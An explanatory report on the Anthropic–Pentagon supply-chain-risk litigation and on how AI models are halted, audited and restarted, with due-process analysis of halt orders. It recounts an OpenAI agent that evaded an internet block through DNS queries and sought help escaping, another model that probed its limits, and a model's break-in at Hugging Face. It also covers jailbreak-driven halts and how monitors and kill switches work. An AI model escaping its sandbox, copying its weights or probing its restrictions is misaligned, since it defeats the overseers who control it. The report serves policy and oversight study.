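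Anthropic's Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be very serious. He also thought AI made possible new kinds of surveillance that existing law did not address. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. The Pentagon held that a private company should not be able to veto lawful military operations. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, said Anthropic had proposed in December that officials call the company in real time to ask for exceptions. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation, although Amodei later told the Pentagon that the company did not object.

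Both positions are reasonable in a contract negotiation. A commander can't rely on a supplier who might refuse permission in the middle of an operation, and a company can decline to sell its product for a job it thinks the product will do badly. Usually, two sides that can't agree don't sign a contract.

Hegseth instead gave Amodei an ultimatum on 24 February. If Anthropic did not accept the Pentagon's wording by 5 p.m. on 27 February, he would either declare the company a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. The threats implied that Anthropic was both essential and a danger to national security. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February.

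### Four actions in five days

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, President Trump posted on Truth Social that every federal agency must immediately stop using Anthropic's technology. Just over an hour later, Hegseth posted on X that he was directing the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, and that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. The formal designations followed on 3 March, under two statutes.

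| Action | What it required | Legal authority | Result in court so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| President's post, 27 February | All federal agencies stop using Anthropic's products, with a six-month phase-out for some | None cited in the post | California court barred agencies from carrying it out |
| Hegseth's contractor ban, 27 February | Military contractors, suppliers and partners stop all business with Anthropic | None, as the government later conceded | Unlawful |
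| Designation under 10 U.S.C. 3252, 3 March | Excludes Anthropic from supplying the Pentagon's national security systems | Section 3252 | Unlawful |
| Designation under 41 U.S.C. 4713, 3 March | Excludes Claude from the Pentagon's supply chain, including through subcontractors | Section 4713 | Upheld 2 to 1, with a rehearing request pending |

Congress created the power in section 3252 because it worried that a global technology industry left military networks open to attack. The section covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage, maliciously add unwanted functions to, or otherwise subvert a national security system, such as one used for intelligence or commanding forces. The Secretary does not have to warn the supplier, but he must consult procurement officials, determine in writing that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available, and tell congressional committees which alternatives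 he considered.

Section 4713 comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, and its definition is broader. As the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) explains, it covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage, maliciously add unwanted functions to, extract data from or "otherwise manipulate" information technology. The agency must normally give the supplier notice and a chance to respond before acting. If an urgent national security interest requires immediate action, the agency can postpone both until it has dealt with the urgent problem, but it must then provide them as soon as practicable.

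Neither statute lets the Pentagon control a supplier's ordinary commercial sales. Of the four actions, only Hegseth's contractor ban could have threatened the public version of Claude. Read literally, the ban covered any cloud company that sold services to the military and rented computers to Anthropic.

### How agencies and contractors responded

Civilian agencies moved quickly. On the day of the President's post, the General Services Administration told agencies that USAi, a government AI service, would suspend all Anthropic models, and the Office of Personnel Management blocked access to Claude. The Treasury announced on 2 March that it was ending all use of the models, and it had removed them by the end of that week. The National Nuclear Security Administration told its teams to pause work that used Anthropic's models. The Department of Health and Human Services asked its staff to find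 out which work depended on Claude and what could replace it. Ideally an agency would do this before an order takes effect, but the President's post left no time.

The Pentagon had a much longer deadline: on 5 March its chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products from all systems and networks within 180 days, which would be 1 September, and to apply the ban to contractors. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarises the appeals court's opinion, dates the order 6 March and says removal was supposed to happen "as soon as practical" within that limit. Hegseth said Anthropic would keep providing its services for up to six months, and the President threatened the company with civil and criminal consequences if it was not helpful.

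This makes the Pentagon's claim of urgency harder to accept. If officials feared that Anthropic would sabotage Claude, they took a large risk by using it for another six months. A better defence is that suddenly removing software during military operations is also dangerous, so the Pentagon could urgently need to stop new purchases while replacing existing systems gradually. But that would justify an immediate pause on new contracts, not a permanent exclusion without a hearing.

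Contractors had the most trouble working out what the orders required. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic to ask about them. One partner switched to a competing model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration, which is not a defence agency. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cost it 50% to 100% of its revenue from defence contractors and related clients, and reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

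Government lawyers later described much narrower restrictions to the California court. According to a post on Wiley Rein's site, *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, they said contractors could use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon. A contractor could also use it under a general licence to write software for a national security system, unless the Pentagon separately told it not to. A company that had read only Hegseth's post could not have known this. Much of the early damage probably came from an order that officials had not properly drafted, and any emergency order that affects third parties could cause the same problem.

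### The California case

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because Congress requires challenges to section 4713 orders to go directly to the Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit. It challenged the other three actions in the federal district court in San Francisco, where the case went to Judge Rita Lin.

Lin granted a preliminary injunction on 26 March, seventeen days after Anthropic sued. It restored the situation that existed before 27 February, but did not require the Pentagon to use Claude or prevent the department from lawfully switching to another supplier. The government appealed on 2 April but did not ask for an emergency stay. National Review's *No, the D.C. Circuit Did Not Give Trump a Victory over Anthropic* noted that the administration was reportedly obeying the injunction and letting employees and contractors keep using Claude.

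On 27 August Lin granted Anthropic summary judgment, a final decision without a trial, on most of its claims.

The First Amendment forbids the government from retaliating against a company for protected speech. To prove retaliation, Anthropic had to show that its speech was a substantial motive for measures that would deter an ordinary person from speaking. The government could still win by proving that it would have taken the same measures regardless of the speech.

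Officials' own words provided plenty of evidence about motive. Hegseth's post accused Anthropic of "arrogance and betrayal". In a memo supporting the designation, Michael cited the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as a reason its risk level had risen. The government replied that it had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, and that it would have judged the risk the same if the company had refused in private. Timing alone can't disprove this, because Amodei rejected the term and criticised it in the same public statement.

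Lin found other reasons to reject the government's explanation. Anthropic's restrictions had been in force for two years, and the record contained no evidence that officials had raised a supply chain risk before the dispute became public. The government had also argued that Anthropic might secretly alter Claude whatever the contract said. If so, accepting the term would not have solved the problem. Courts apply a more lenient test when the government responds to speech as an employer or customer. Lin held that this test did not apply because the measures went far beyond ending a contract, and that the government would have failed it anyway.

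Lin held that due process entitled Anthropic to notice and a chance to respond because the government had both harmed its reputation and taken away its right to compete for federal work. Without a real emergency, the government had to provide these before acting. She relied partly on the D.C. Circuit's decision a few days earlier in a case brought by the Chinese company Hesai.

A hearing could have corrected a basic technical mistake. Officials mainly feared, as Michael had warned, that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of a military operation. But the company cannot access, alter or shut down a model once it is running on the Pentagon's systems. Any new version has to replace the old one completely, and the Pentagon tests it first. By summary judgment, the government no longer claimed that Anthropic had this sort of remote control. Anthropic could have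 explained this in a short letter, which is the best practical argument in the dispute for hearing from a company first.

The government conceded that no statute authorised the contractor ban, which made the question of statutory authority easy to decide. It argued instead that the ban had no legal effect. Lin disagreed because Hegseth had announced the ban without qualification, effective immediately, and had never withdrawn it.

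Lin also held that Anthropic did not fit the definition in section 3252, which concerns adversaries and covert attacks, not a supplier that openly insists on a contract term. Hegseth had also failed to follow the required procedure. He wrote that less intrusive measures were unavailable, but nothing in the record showed that anyone had considered them, and his six identical notices to congressional committees did not discuss any. Pentagon regulations required the under secretary for intelligence to assess the risk, but Michael, who runs research and engineering, did so while he was still negotiating the contract with Anthropic.

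The government's whole rationale was in Michael's four-page memo, dated 2 March, one business day after Hegseth publicly announced the decision. On 4 March, after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract and wrote that the two sides were "very close". In a court declaration on 17 March, he warned that Anthropic might shut off Claude during an operation. In a second declaration a week later, he discussed only the risk of harmful updates. By April, officials were talking to Anthropic about using Mythos for sensitive work. Lin concluded that the official reasons appeared to be a pretext.

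The inconsistencies matter more than the memo's length. An agency in a real emergency may have only four pages ready, and a court should not punish it for that. It is much harder to explain why an official would try to sign a contract with a company two days after calling it an unacceptable threat.

The government won on some points. Lin rejected the claim that the President had exceeded his constitutional powers, because Anthropic had not developed the argument enough. She also found that five agencies, including NASA and the Department of Commerce, had taken only interim steps, not final decisions, though most of Anthropic's other claims against them succeeded. The permanent relief stops agencies from carrying out the President's directive but lets them end contracts lawfully. Lin refused to delay the relief for even seven days, noting that the government had obeyed the earlier injunction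 for five months and had identified no resulting harm.

### The D.C. Circuit case

Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit for an emergency stay on 11 March. The court denied it on 8 April but agreed to hear the case quickly. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports that the judges weighed a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against interference with the military's choice of AI suppliers during an active conflict. They accepted that Anthropic was likely to suffer some irreparable harm, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

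The oral argument on 19 May was about trust. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reported that Sharon Swingle, for the government, warned of a "very real prospect of new red lines" and said the Pentagon had not used a milder measure because it had to act quickly. Kelly Dunbar, for Anthropic, replied that a Pentagon that distrusted the company could simply stop buying from it. Judge Gregory Katsas suggested the Pentagon might have a valid concern even without a remote "kill switch", because the model was unpredictable. Judge Karen Henderson said she saw no evidence of malice.

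The Pentagon was meanwhile reconsidering its decision. On 4 June Anthropic told the court that it had received the result. The exclusion evidently stayed in place, since two weeks later the company asked to combine a second petition with the first. Further written arguments ended in August, and the court ruled on 25 September, 200 days after Anthropic's first petition. Katsas wrote the opinion denying both petitions, Judge Neomi Rao joined him, and Henderson dissented.

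Anthropic argued that section 4713, the law on supply chain risks, was meant for hostile states and other bad actors, but the majority held that it requires neither bad motives nor secrecy. *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by CCIA, a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in the case, explains that the judges gave "manipulate" and "deny" neutral dictionary meanings. To manipulate a product can mean to control it skilfully, and to deny a function can mean to decline to provide it. On this reading, the question was what Anthropic does, regardless of its reasons.

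The majority pointed out that Anthropic trains Claude to refuse certain tasks. These restrictions had stopped government users more than once, and the dispute over a military operation had left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would do what it needed. The majority concluded that the Pentagon had "ample support" for finding a risk.

The California record makes this evidence look weaker. One of the refusals occurred because the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial model instead of the government version, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The military contract prohibited surveillance and autonomous weapons, but Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing those terms. Even so, a military customer could reasonably want a model that refuses less, and the majority is right that good intentions don't make software more dependable.

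The majority gave the Pentagon "more deference" because the case involved national security assessments. It held that weighing the risks of a new technology was part of the Secretary's job. Lin also accepted that courts owe the government deference on national security, but she required an "articulable basis" for thinking Anthropic would commit sabotage. Under the majority's definition, the Pentagon did not need to expect sabotage, so its prediction was much easier to defend.

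The majority upheld the Pentagon's decision to exclude Anthropic immediately on urgent national security grounds (Samuel Morse, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). It found no due process violation because the Pentagon had promptly told Anthropic about the exclusion and the reasons for it, then given the company a fair chance to contest it.

The process was slower than "promptly" suggests. Anthropic (2026) said in its court brief that it received notice on 4 March but did not receive the formal determination until 19 March, ten days after it sued. The decision on reconsideration came about three months after the exclusion began. Kaspersky, by comparison, could respond in writing before agencies had to start removing its software.

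On the free speech claim, the majority found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for supporting AI regulation. Lin had rejected a similar explanation a month earlier.

In dissent, Henderson concluded from the statute's wording and legislative history that Congress was targeting "nefarious actors" who use deception to subvert systems. She warned that under the majority's reading, any contractor willing to enforce restrictions the Pentagon considers unreasonable presents "not only a risk but a certainty" of manipulation.

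The text partly supports both readings. Congress wrote "any person" in 2018, after using "an adversary" in the earlier military statute, and it attached "maliciously" to only one item in the list. Both choices favour the majority. But "otherwise manipulate" comes after sabotage, malicious functions and data extraction, and a general phrase at the end of such a list normally covers only similar acts. Henderson's reading is more convincing because the majority's has odd results. A program that locks when its licence expires would "deny" a function to its user, but few people would call the licence a supply chain risk. AI developers commonly train their models to refuse some requests, so the Pentagon could probably use the same reasoning against many of them.

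### Why the courts disagreed

The two rulings are legally compatible because they concern different orders. Lin ruled on section 3252, which requires an adversary, and the D.C. Circuit ruled on section 4713, which does not use that word. Section 4713 also specifically allows an agency to delay notice in urgent cases. A judge could therefore agree with Lin that Anthropic was not an adversary and still uphold the section 4713 designation.

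The courts also reviewed actions of very different scope. Lin considered the President's government-wide order and Hegseth's ban on private business with Anthropic, neither of which looked like a measured response to a risk in military software. Punishment was easier to see in the whole set of actions than in the section 4713 exclusion alone, which covered only the Pentagon's own supply chain. This is probably the main reason Lin found retaliation and the D.C. Circuit did not.

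The two courts also had different records. Lin considered evidence outside the Pentagon's official file, including Michael's friendly email, because the file already suggested bad faith. She was also reviewing a decision the Pentagon had made without hearing from Anthropic. The D.C. Circuit ruled after the Pentagon had received the company's objections and reconsidered, so the court could treat the later procedure as a remedy for the lack of an earlier one.

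These differences don't fully explain why the courts disagreed. Both examined the same dispute and the same few days in early March, but they reached different conclusions about why Hegseth had acted and whether he had time to hear from Anthropic first. If Lin was right that there was no emergency, it is hard to see why the Pentagon needed to delay notice under the other statute.

### The request for a rehearing

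On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to reconsider its ruling, either through the same three judges or the full court. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports the company's argument that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility. Anthropic also argued that the Secretary had skipped the notice Congress required, and that the decision conflicts with Supreme Court precedent and with Lin's ruling.

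On 20 November, the full court had not yet decided whether to take the case, but Morse predicted that it probably would. He based this on three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit reversed rulings that had favoured the executive. Three cases are little evidence, and appeals courts rarely grant such requests, but the divided vote and the importance of the question improve Anthropic's chances.

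In California, the government's appeal against the March injunction had been on hold at both sides' request until the D.C. Circuit ruled. Lin's final judgment in August has since replaced that injunction, so the government would now have to challenge the judgment to restore the President's order. For now, the Pentagon can use the section 4713 designation to keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' military work, but Lin's judgment prevents civilian agencies from enforcing the President's ban.

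## What stopping an AI system takes in practice

How quickly an AI system can be halted depends mostly on who runs the computers that hold the model's weights. In June, Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 from hundreds of millions of people in one evening by changing its own service. If it had published the weights for download, no order to Anthropic could have cut off access that way.

| What stops | Who must act | Speed in known cases | What keeps running |
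|---|---|---|---|
| Public access through the developer | The developer | The same evening (Anthropic, June 2026) | Other models, and the developer's own use |
| Access through cloud companies | The cloud company, sometimes the developer | No separate figure from June | Anything the order or contract doesn't cover |
| Research jobs and training | The developer | 35 seconds after a decision, but 2.5 hours after an alert in September 2026 | Public products |
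| Internal use by staff | The developer | No figure | Public products, and saved copies of the weights |
| Copies on government systems | The agency | The same day for one shared service, up to 180 days at the Pentagon | Everyone else's access |
| Published weights | Everyone who holds a copy | Never complete | Every copy whose holder ignores the order |

### Public access

A customer's request normally goes first to the developer's servers, which check the account and the model name, then pass the request to the computers that hold the weights. To withdraw a model, the developer sets those servers to refuse requests for it. Anthropic kept all its other models available on 12 June, so customers could switch to an older Claude, though probably with worse results.

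Cutting off only some people was much harder. An account usually shows an email address, a payment card and a rough location, none of which proves nationality. Business accounts are harder still, because one company may send requests for thousands of staff or customers. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls to check users' nationality, but nobody could have built those in an evening. A company that has to cut off users by nationality in a hurry will therefore cut off everyone. An order can be both quick and narrow if it sorts users by something the company already records, such as the account or the product.

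Many businesses use a model through a cloud company, which may run it in its own data centres. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*, cited Bloomberg's reporting that large models run in data centres around the world and that the developer may not control all of those data centres. Engineers also design these systems to keep running if any one site fails, which makes them harder to stop.

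Anthropic said in June that it was removing access for all users, but it did not explain in that statement who switched the models off at cloud companies. A developer can depend heavily on these companies. When a power failure hit one cloud company's data centre, OpenAI had copies of its databases elsewhere, but the cloud company had to intervene manually to move a whole region's work. An order addressed only to the developer relies on the developer's contracts with cloud companies, so a careful order would name those companies too.

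### Research jobs and training

OpenAI has described its own halt system in some detail. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system can stop a research job's model output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The Chinese news report 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026) explains the steps:

1. A monitoring system spots a problem and sends the job's identification number to Control Room.
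2. The next time the job asks the model for output, the computers running the model check whether the job still has permission.
3. If Control Room has marked the job as stopped, they refuse.

Stopping can take up to 35 seconds because the computers store permissions for a short time instead of checking constantly. If Control Room breaks down or somebody tampers with it, the computers refuse every request until it is working again, which engineers call failing closed. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese summary of OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* from 日本時事新聞, adds that the method works even if researchers never wrote a stop function into their programs.

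A large group of agents, which are AI models that carry out tasks using tools such as web browsers, can still do a lot of work in 35 seconds. OpenAI has put 10,000 agents to work on a single mathematics problem, and at that scale the delay allows about 97 hours of combined work. A halt also can't undo what an agent has already done, and any program the agent has started on somebody else's computer keeps running.

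People take much longer to decide to halt an AI system than the system takes to carry out the halt. On 20 September 2026 an OpenAI agent in a training run got around a block on internet access. It could still reach the domain name system, which turns web names into numerical addresses, and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot. An alert went off about 12 minutes after the first successful question, and an employee acknowledged it three minutes later. According to Stan, the run should then have stopped automatically but did not, and staff stopped it manually about two and a half hours after the alert.

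*What Would It Take to Restart?* (Zinner, 2026) recounts from OpenAI's incident report that the agent sent 18 more questions after its first success. Fourteen were about its assigned task, identifying the author of a blog post. In the other four, it asked for help getting online or escaping by a different route.

Fortune reported in August that OpenAI's rules gave staff 30 minutes to establish that an alert was a false alarm, and otherwise required them to pause the run immediately. In September they took about five times as long. Control Room, which OpenAI announced in November, may prevent another failed automatic stop, but it can't help much when staff are unsure whether to use it. A government order would add delay, because officials first have to learn of the danger. OpenAI disclosed the September incident to the public five days later.

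After ending the affected run, OpenAI paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and nearly all use of them with tools. OpenAI says the pause lasted from 20 September to 1 October. *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a report in the Chinese newspaper 北京商报, says that ChatGPT and the service other companies use to build on OpenAI's models kept running. A developer can therefore stop its most advanced research for eleven days without interrupting service to its customers.

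Blocking a model's output works well for stopping reinforcement learning, because the model has to attempt tasks before it can learn from the results. It would not necessarily stop pretraining, the earlier stage in which a model learns to predict stored text. Stopping pretraining requires ending the job on the training computers. Developers save copies of the weights during training, so they can usually resume from the last copy and lose little except time on expensive chips. But a saved copy is a working model, and staff could keep using it unless the order also covers internal use.

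### Internal use

METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, made the case for covering internal use in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025). Agents inside a company could sabotage its research or copy their own weights to outside computers, and tests before public release would not catch them. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face supports this argument. 日本時事新聞 reported that the model mainly responsible was a research model that OpenAI never planned to release, so an order against releasing it would not have prevented the break-in.

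Before releasing a model, OpenAI lets employees use it for ordinary work, where it can reach the internet, the company's source code and its internal messages. OpenAI describes Control Room as a system for research jobs, so the company could reasonably read an order that names only Control Room as not covering the staff version of ChatGPT or the coding tool Codex. An order to stop internal use should therefore name all three.

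OpenAI has voluntarily stopped internal use of a model at least once. IT Brief New Zealand reported that the company halted staff access to a model that kept probing its surroundings after it hit restrictions. OpenAI studied the failures, added tests based on them and rebuilt parts of its monitoring before restoring limited staff access.

### Copies on government systems

The litigation over Anthropic's exclusion established that the company cannot shut off Claude on the Pentagon's systems, so the Pentagon has to do it. One shared AI service dropped Claude on the day of the President's order in February, while the Pentagon gave itself 180 days. An agency can switch off a shared online service much more easily than it can replace a model that other military software depends on.

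A halt order addressed to the developer would leave these copies running. The government would need a second order to its own agencies, and CISA could not issue it for military or intelligence systems.

### Published weights

When a developer publishes a model's weights, everyone who downloads them has a complete copy. The copy can run without contacting the developer, so the developer can't shut it down. Whoever has it can rename it, pass it on, or train it further to remove its refusals. If the developer later discovers a danger, it can publish a safer version, but people who want the dangerous one will keep it. Stolen weights present the same problem.

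An order could still require sites such as Hugging Face to take down the files, which would make new copies harder to find. It could require cloud companies to stop running the model for customers. That could reduce use considerably, because the largest models need specialised chips that most people rent. An order could also stop the developer from publishing the next version.

The model would remain with people who own enough chips to run it, people outside the country's jurisdiction and people willing to break the law. They would include the foreign intelligence services that Commerce said it was worried about in June. Recalling published weights might therefore help if a model does damage in ordinary use, but it would do little against deliberate misuse. The government has a much better chance of preventing harm if it acts before publication.

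### The harm from stopping

The evidence about harm in June comes mainly from people with a commercial interest in getting the models back, such as Legion LegalTech and the cybersecurity executives who appealed to the government. The harm to defenders is still plausible, because a security team that uses a model to find flaws in its own software loses that help immediately, while attackers who use other models are unaffected.

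Anthropic argued that other public models could do the same work as Fable 5. If so, defenders could have switched to those models, and the harm to them would have been smaller. They would have lost most on the tasks that Mythos 5 did better than any rival, which are also the tasks where it would help an attacker most. Commerce sensibly restored Mythos 5 first to organisations that defend critical infrastructure, but they had to wait fourteen days.

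The Colonial Pipeline shutdown in May 2021 gives an idea of what happens when a service people depend on stops and has no quick replacement. The pipeline carries nearly half of the East Coast's fuel. Ransomware hit the company's business computers, and Colonial stopped the pipeline because it feared the attack would spread to the controls. Drivers rushed to fill their tanks, and thousands of petrol stations ran out of fuel. Like Anthropic five years later, Colonial shut everything down because it could not quickly separate the part that was at risk.

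Unlike a driver who depends on a pipeline, an AI customer can often switch to a competitor within hours. Switching leaves the service available to others unless so many customers move at once that the competitor runs short of computing power. However, fuel depots and petrol stations still hold some stock when a pipeline shuts down, while a halted model stops working for everyone immediately. A business that has tested its software with only one model may need weeks to check that another is safe to use.

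Halting a model would do the most harm if hospitals, power companies or water suppliers depended on it and had no fallback. An agency that wants to be able to halt models should find out beforehand whether any of them do. The Department of Health and Human Services had no time to do this in February.

The disruption a halt causes also depends on its length. On 11 December 2024 an internal change disrupted every OpenAI service, and full recovery took four hours and 22 minutes. Customers who depend on AI already have to plan for outages like this, so most of them should be able to bear a halt of a few hours while officials check the facts. The same reasoning does not extend to a halt of nineteen days.

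### Checking that the system has stopped

Officials can check a halt on public access themselves in minutes, by sending requests from test accounts with the developer and each cloud company. These tests would not reveal a private service for selected customers, or the same weights sold under a new name.

Evidence about research and internal use is inside the company. CISA's experience with its Cisco order suggests that inspectors need something to check a company's own report against. An AI developer's equivalent would be the records of the computers that run its models, which should show which jobs requested output and which requests the computers rejected. Electricity use is a weaker check because it can show that chips are busy but not which model they are running, and a developer that halts one model will probably use its chips for another.

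A system that fails closed is also simple to test. An inspector could ask OpenAI to switch off Control Room at an agreed time and see whether any frontier research job keeps running. Governments should run such tests before an emergency, because OpenAI's automatic stop failed in September when the company expected it to work. Stan reported that California's governor signed an order on 18 September telling state officials to advance a "kill switch" for the most advanced models and to check regularly that it works.

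However, if a central halt system fails closed, a fault in it could stop everything it controls. The December 2024 outage similarly began when OpenAI installed a new tool to collect data from its hundreds of computer clusters, which was meant to help make its services more reliable. An accidental stop is tolerable for research, but riskier for a service that the public relies on. OpenAI's public products use a separate system with its own means of taking a model down, according to 凤凰网.

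### Evidence for a restart

OpenAI set two conditions for ending its September pause, quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026): it had to confirm that it had closed the gap and do more red-teaming, in which testers try to defeat a system's defences. It added blocks in two independent layers before work resumed. It abandoned the affected training run for good and planned a new one with more measures to keep the model to its task, since the old run had already penalised this sort of escape.

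These were reasonable conditions, but OpenAI decided for itself whether it had met them. Zinner asks whether a company that has lost control of a model should make that decision alone. Outsiders can at least examine the evidence, as METR and another research organisation, Redwood Research, did in their own published reports on the July break-in. A government could require a similar review before a restart, although this would lengthen the halt.

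OpenAI itself has proposed a stricter standard. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. Ideally these would be safety cases, the detailed, evidence-based arguments that aviation and nuclear power companies use to justify a risk. OpenAI acknowledged that AI developers will struggle to make theirs as rigorous.

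The events of September showed why a reviewer should test the assumptions in such a document. OpenAI's existing safety case assumed that the model could not reach the live internet, and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The model could reach it, and although monitoring worked as assumed, detection did not lead to a prompt stop. Before a restart after this kind of failure, the developer should have to explain the cause, show that testers can't get around the repair, demonstrate the stop procedure in a timed test, and account for anything the model sent or left outside the company.

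Lifting a halt over a jailbreak requires different evidence. In the Fable 5 case, Anthropic could have shown that the reported technique and close variations no longer worked. The government could not sensibly have demanded a model that nobody can jailbreak, because Anthropic doubts that any developer can currently build one, and the halt might never have ended. Where doubts remain, officials can restore access in stages, as Commerce did with Mythos 5, and monitor use by a small group of known users before readmitting everyone else.

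## Notice and a hearing before or after a halt order

A developer usually knows more about its own model than the officials who want to halt it, so it is well placed to spot mistakes in their reasoning. It also has a financial motive to call any halt a mistake. The Fifth Amendment's guarantee of due process determines whether officials must hear from the developer before they order a halt or may wait until afterwards. Courts have no fixed rule for this and start from the test in Mathews v. Eldridge, a 1976 case about disability benefits.

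### The three-part test

In *Mathews v. Eldridge*, a man whose disability benefits the government had stopped argued that he should have had a hearing first. The U.S. Supreme Court told judges to weigh three things in such cases:

- the private interest that the government's action affects
- the risk that the existing procedure will lead to a mistake, and how much extra procedure would probably help
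- the government's interest, including the cost and work that extra procedure would involve

Eldridge lost because the Court decided that a full hearing could wait until after the payments stopped. But officials had already told him what they planned to do and given him a chance to reply in writing, which he did. The case therefore supports postponing a trial-like hearing. It gives much less support for issuing a halt order without warning. Notice before a halt could be as simple as an email that sets out the evidence and a deadline for responding.

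The Court did not say how much weight to give each factor. In a dispute over an AI model, the private and government interests could both be very large, since a company might lose much of its business and officials might be trying to prevent a serious attack. The two sides would then argue mostly about whether a reply from the developer would be likely to prevent a mistake.

### What a developer has to lose

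Before judges apply the test, the developer has to show that the government took away "property" or "liberty" in the constitutional sense. If it can't, it has no right to a hearing, no matter how careless the order was.

A developer with a model on sale should be able to show a protected property interest. The D.C. Circuit (2014) dealt with a similar question in *Ralls Corporation v. Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States*. Ralls had bought four companies with plans for wind farms in Oregon, and the President prohibited the purchase on national security grounds. The court held that Ralls's property rights were complete once the sale closed, and that the government could not weaken them by warning that it might act later. It rejected the government's argument that Ralls had no protected property because Ralls had known the President might step in and had not asked for approval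 beforehand.

The same reasoning should cover a developer's ownership of the weights and its contracts with its customers, which count as property. It also suggests that Lutnick did not reduce Anthropic's rights much in June 2026 when he reserved the power to reimpose export controls.

If Congress let developers release models only under licences that the government could revoke at any time, a developer that lost its licence would have a weaker claim to a hearing. The judges in *Ralls* distinguished an older case about claims on Iranian assets because those claims depended on licences of that kind. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) called due process concerns "negligible" for a system in which the government approves models before release, though it advised regulators to define what a developer is entitled to and from when. That assessment is reasonable for an unreleased model, but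 it does not apply to one that customers already use.

A developer can also claim a loss of liberty under the "stigma-plus" doctrine if the government damages its reputation and changes its legal position. The doctrine comes from a 1971 case in which a police chief posted notices in liquor shops forbidding them to sell to a particular woman. Besides damage to its reputation, the company must show that it lost a legal right, such as the right to compete for government contracts, or that the stigma largely shut it out of its business.

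Two Chinese companies got different results under this doctrine within four days in August 2026. The Pentagon had put both on a public list of "Chinese military companies", which it may not buy from. The drone maker DJI relied only on the claim that the stigma of being listed had shut it out of its business. Judge Garcia rejected this for the D.C. Circuit in *SZ DJI Technology Co., Ltd. v. United States Department of Defense* (2026) because DJI was still, by its own account, the market leader. DJI had also lost the right to sell to the Pentagon, but its lawyers did not properly argue that point. Hesai, which makes laser sensors for cars, did argue it and won.

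An AI developer that lost one model but kept selling others would probably fail as DJI did, so it would do better to rely on its contracts. A foreign developer might have no claim at all. In *National Council of Resistance of Iran v. Department of State*, the D.C. Circuit (2001) held that two foreign organisations had due process rights because they had a presence in the United States and apparently a bank account there. A laboratory that publishes weights from abroad and has no American property or presence could not rely on that reasoning, although American companies running its model could still challenge an order against them.

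### When the government may act first

On 2 October 1906, Chicago health officials told a cold storage company to hand over forty-seven barrels of poultry, which they said had gone bad and wanted to destroy. The company said the poultry was fine and would keep for another three months, leaving plenty of time for a hearing. When the company refused to hand over the barrels, the officials stopped its whole business. The warehouse held about $2 million worth of goods on average.

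In *North American Cold Storage Company v. City of Chicago* (1908), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the city could seize and destroy bad food without hearing from the owner first, because people might eat it. The owner could sue afterwards, and the officials would then have to convince a jury that the food had been bad. The Court also thought that stopping the company's whole business seemed "arbitrary and wholly indefensible", but it did not have to rule on this because the company's lawyer had not pressed the point. Similarly, an official with evidence against one AI model should be reluctant to shut down everything the developer sells.

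A later lawsuit would help an AI developer less than it helped the owner of the poultry. Federal law bars most claims for damages over officials' discretionary decisions, so a developer could prove that a halt was a mistake and still not recover its losses.

The closest precedent for a halt order is probably *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining and Reclamation Association* (1981), because it concerned orders to stop work. Congress had let federal inspectors close a surface mine immediately. According to ELR's *Virginia Surface Mining & Reclamation Ass'n v. Andrus*, a lower court thought that closing a mine for 30 days without notice or a hearing denied due process. The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed, because swift action was necessary to protect public health and safety. It also relied on the law's objective criteria for when inspectors could issue an order, and on the mine operator's right to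 a prompt hearing afterwards, followed by court review.

When Commerce issued its June 2026 export order, it had published no criteria for when a model was too dangerous, and the order was open-ended. The government could still cite *Hodel* for the general idea that it may act before holding a hearing in an emergency, but the comparison is much weaker than it would be under a statute that set criteria and a hearing date.

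Courts also let officials skip notice when a warning would allow the target to defeat the order. In 1974 the Supreme Court upheld the seizure of a yacht without notice, partly because somebody could have sailed it away or hidden it. An AI developer could likewise copy a model's weights to another country before a halt took effect. An AI agent that can read a company's internal messages might learn that staff were about to stop it. Officials would still need some reason to expect such a problem in the particular case.

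### Security cases in which courts required notice

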